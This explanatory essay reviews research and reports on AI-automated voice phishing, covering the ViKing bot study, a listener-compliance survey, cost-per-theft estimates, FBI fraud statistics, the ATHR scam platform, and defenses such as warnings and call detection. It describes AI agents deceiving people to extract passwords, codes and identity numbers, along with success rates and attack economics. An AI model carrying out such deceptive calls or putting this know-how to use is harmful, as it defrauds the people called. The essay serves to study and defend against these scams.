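In September 2024, a month before the UIUC paper, a team in Lisbon tested something much closer to a scam call. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes their phone bot, ViKing, which combined a transcription service, GPT-4 Turbo and a synthetic voice. The team recruited 240 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each played a secretary at a fictitious company and took three calls without knowing that the callers were bots. Two calls were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. In the other, the bot tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number, all of them invented.

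The bot succeeded with 124 of the 240 participants, or 52%. The researchers split them into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. Each cost below is the average price of a scam call, about $0.39, divided by that group's disclosure rate, so it includes the failed calls.

| Instructions to the participant | Disclosed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) | $0.50 |
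| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) | $0.66 |
| Also, examples of what counts as sensitive | 23 of 60 (38%) | $1.00 |
| Also, the company has been attacked by phone before | 20 of 60 (33%) | $1.16 |

The calls that asked for a password are the most relevant to the UIUC scams, and they succeeded least often. The bot got the password from 35 of 80 people (44%), compared with 49 of 80 (61%) for the chief executive's number.

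These rates are probably higher than they would be in real life, because the participants' job in the role-play was to help callers and the password they gave away belonged to nobody. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that their results do not carry over directly to real victims. The differences between the groups are more reliable than the rates, because all four groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

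Like the UIUC agents, ViKing had trouble with passwords. When people spelled something out, the bot often mistook a pause for the end of the answer and interrupted them. In the password calls, these interruptions were associated with failure.

Fang and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that voice agents can perform the actions needed for common scams. ViKing does not contradict that, because it never opened a website or used a password it had obtained. A ViKing call would have ended before the UIUC agent's first action in the bank transfer. But ViKing, which Fang and colleagues do not cite, held responsive phone conversations using services already on sale, which weakens their explanation that technical limits had held such scams back. Conversation was largely a solved problem by the time the Realtime API appeared, and the UIUC study added the actions on the website.

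### What 4,100 listeners said they would do

Participants in a much larger experiment did not role-play, but they also did not talk to the caller. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, surveyed 4,100 US adults. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call, then answered questions about the caller and whether they would do as asked. The recordings used six AI voice systems and some human speakers. Half of the eight researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the six systems.

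Overall, 16.5% of participants would or might have complied, but the story made a large difference. Compliance was highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress. That figure matches the UIUC success rate only by coincidence. Compliance was lowest for calls about a MasterCard or Gmail account, which most resemble the UIUC scams. The odds of compliance were 5.3 times as high for the sister's call as for the MasterCard call, which implies that about one person in ten would or might have complied with the MasterCard call.

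"Might" includes people who answered that they were unsure, and an unsure person has not yet lost anything. A recording also can't respond to the listener, whereas a live agent could reassure someone hesitant, as the UIUC agent did when its victim was confused, or lose someone willing by mishearing them. Participants presumably had to imagine that the frightened voice belonged to their own sister. *It Really Worked!*, a study of 14 people in seven pairs of relatives or friends, was more realistic because it placed calls in a cloned familiar voice from a trusted number, but its sample is too small to give a useful rate.

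Heiding and colleagues found that listeners' ratings of the caller's persuasiveness were the best predictor of compliance. This finding is less informative than it may seem because the same person gave both answers, and someone willing to comply is unlikely to rate the caller unpersuasive. In the more useful comparison with human speakers, the best AI voices scored about as well as people and sometimes slightly better. The researchers conclude that the main present risk is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion.

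WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment on the long deception that precedes a fake investment, and reports that AI may handle most of it more effectively than people do. This gives some support to the press's claim that bots beat human fraudsters, but only for building trust over time, not for a three-minute call from someone posing as a bank.

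### Profit per hour and cost per theft

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what a scammer could earn. A scammer who paid a human caller US wages would lose $27 an hour. One using a voice model from OpenAI, Meta or Play.AI would also lose money, while one using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs would make between $1 and $3 an hour.

A loss for OpenAI's model is compatible with the UIUC figure of under $0.75 per success. Converted to an hourly rate, the successful UIUC calls cost between about $3.50 and $9 for four of the scams and $49 for the bank transfer, but those calls went to a victim who agreed to everything. Hourly profit also depends on the time spent on people who refuse and on how much each victim loses, an amount the UIUC study did not estimate.

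The profit estimates could be too low or too high. The researchers put the cost of building such a system at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time, and calculated that the ElevenLabs version would need 226 days of continuous calling to earn it back. That assumes one call at a time, and a scammer running a hundred calls at once would need just over two days, if there were enough people to call. But US wages are the wrong comparison, because the scam industry runs many of its call centers in poorer countries. Heiding has acknowledged in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, but expects that to change in the coming years.

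The UIUC and survey results can be combined into a rough cost per theft. The 25 UIUC calls cost about $0.65 each if failed calls cost as much as successful ones. Dividing that by both the compliance rate and the success rate gives:

cost per theft = cost per call ÷ (compliance rate × success rate) = $0.65 ÷ (0.165 × 0.36) ≈ $11

This is the same as dividing the $1.82 cost per success by 16.5%, and it corresponds to about 17 answered calls per theft.

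The $11 is only an illustration. It is based on every refusal costing as much as a full-length call, although many people would hang up within seconds. If refusals cost nothing, the compliance rate would not affect the result, and the cost would fall back to $1.82. Unanswered calls would add some connection costs. The 16.5% compliance rate is also an average over stories that the UIUC agents did not use. At a rate of 10%, which is closer to that of the account-support calls, the cost would be about $18, and about $125 for the bank transfer alone. The uncertainty from having only 25 calls gives the $11 a range of $7 to $22.

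Stated compliance is the weakest part of the estimate, because saying in a survey that one might do what a caller asks is a much smaller step than reading out a username, a password and then a code. If only a tenth of those people followed through, the cost would be ten times higher, but the resulting $110 is still small compared with the balance of many bank accounts. The price of the calls is therefore unlikely to hold such scams back. Finding people who answer and believe the caller, and getting the money past the bank, are probably bigger obstacles.

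### What fraud records can show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual count from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, tracked AI separately for the first time. It lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. In the categories closest to the UIUC scams, complaints mentioning AI account for only about 1% of losses, with $7 million of the $798 million lost to people impersonating the government and $19 million of the $2.1 billion lost to fake technical and customer support.

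None of these numbers is a count of autonomous calls. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the center applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. That would leave out victims who didn't realize they were talking to a voice agent. It would also include some who mistook a human caller for a machine, and those who encountered AI only in a written message or a fake video.

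The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole cost over $8 billion. It says the gap between that total and the losses reported as involving AI shows that many victims don't realize how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would be just as large if most of those scams had used no AI.

Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million. The report gives no evidence that voice agents caused the increase. Its section on call centers describes raids and about 175 arrests in India, where people ran the operations.

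Evidence from OpenAI also suggests that people still run these scams. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that the company had banned, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation, and they fitted AI into existing schemes. The more ambitious networks pasted in a target's messages and asked ChatGPT to write the next reply in the voice of an invented investment expert, but a person still had to pass the messages back and forth. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT to support a similar range of schemes, including impersonating the police.

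OpenAI can report only what it detects on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people the company investigates may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A gang that wrote its scripts with ChatGPT and made its calls with another company's voice model would look to OpenAI like a gang that used AI only for writing.

At least one criminal product now advertises AI agents that handle scam calls. In April 2026, Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* described ATHR, a platform on sale for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It sends emails with a fake security alert and a phone number. When someone calls the number, a person or an AI agent answers, follows a script about suspicious activity on the account, and asks for a six-digit verification code.

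ATHR's design avoids two of the difficulties in the UIUC study. Victims type their passwords into a fake web page, so the agent does not have to hear them correctly. Because victims make the call themselves, the agent talks mainly to people the email has already half convinced. The study's assumption that victims are credulous is therefore much less artificial for these calls.

How well ATHR works is unknown. Abnormal AI sells protection against such emails, so it benefits when people take the threat seriously. Its screenshots show a dashboard with 243 interactions and some captured passwords, but not how many calls the AI agent handled or whether anyone lost money. Abnormal AI describes the agent obtaining a code, but not logging in to an account and moving funds as the UIUC agent did.

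### Warnings, recognition and detection

Of the defenses these studies tested, warnings have the best evidence. In the ViKing experiment, they cut disclosure by more than half, from 77% to 33%. General advice to be discreet reduced disclosure, and adding examples of what not to reveal reduced it by about the same amount again. Adding a warning about past attacks lowered it only from 38% to 33%, which could easily be chance with 60 people in each group. Participants took their calls soon after reading the instructions, so the effect would probably be weaker months after reading a bank's leaflet. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that raising the attacker's cost per success from $0.50 to $1.16 might deter attackers. That seems optimistic, but warnings are still worthwhile if they protect more than half of the people who would otherwise have disclosed information.

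Of the 116 participants who kept their information, 48 ended the bot's attempt by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email, without refusing or arguing. A bank customer can similarly avoid giving information to a scammer by hanging up and calling the number printed on the card. The number needs to come from the card because ATHR's emails supply their own.

Teaching people to recognize AI voices looks much less promising. Listeners in the survey by Heiding and colleagues correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time, because they called most voices AI, including most of the human ones. Averaging the two gives an accuracy of 47% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Frequent AI users did no better than people who never used it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which had human and AI voices read identical scam scripts, similarly concludes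 that the cues people rely on no longer match what synthetic voices can do.

Recognizing that a caller is a bot may not stop people from giving up information. After the ViKing calls, the researchers revealed that the callers were bots, and 82% of participants said they had realized this at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that number, and some participants may have noticed only during a later call. But if it is roughly right, at least 81 of the 124 people who gave up information had spotted the bot. This makes sense, since honest companies use automated callers too. Heiding and colleagues therefore recommend that public campaigns teach people to recognize manipulation instead of synthetic speech.

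Software that listens during the call could in principle detect scams better than people do, but there is little evidence that it does. Figueiredo and colleagues propose that phone networks look for suspicious call patterns, speech characteristics and response times, but they did not test the idea. In a quarter of ViKing's calls, its replies took more than two seconds on average. That delay would have been a useful clue, but models that work directly in speech are designed partly to remove it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that detection of synthetic voices still lags behind detection of synthetic images and video. Software could instead judge what the caller says, as in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting how a voice phishing call will unfold. Such a detector could also catch human scammers.

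Banks can also help freeze stolen money after the call. In 2025 the FBI worked with them on 3,900 reported thefts totaling $1.16 billion and froze $679 million (58%). These thefts were reported early enough for the FBI to attempt a freeze, so the rate for all fraud must be far lower. But freezing a transfer works equally well whether the caller was a person or a voice agent.
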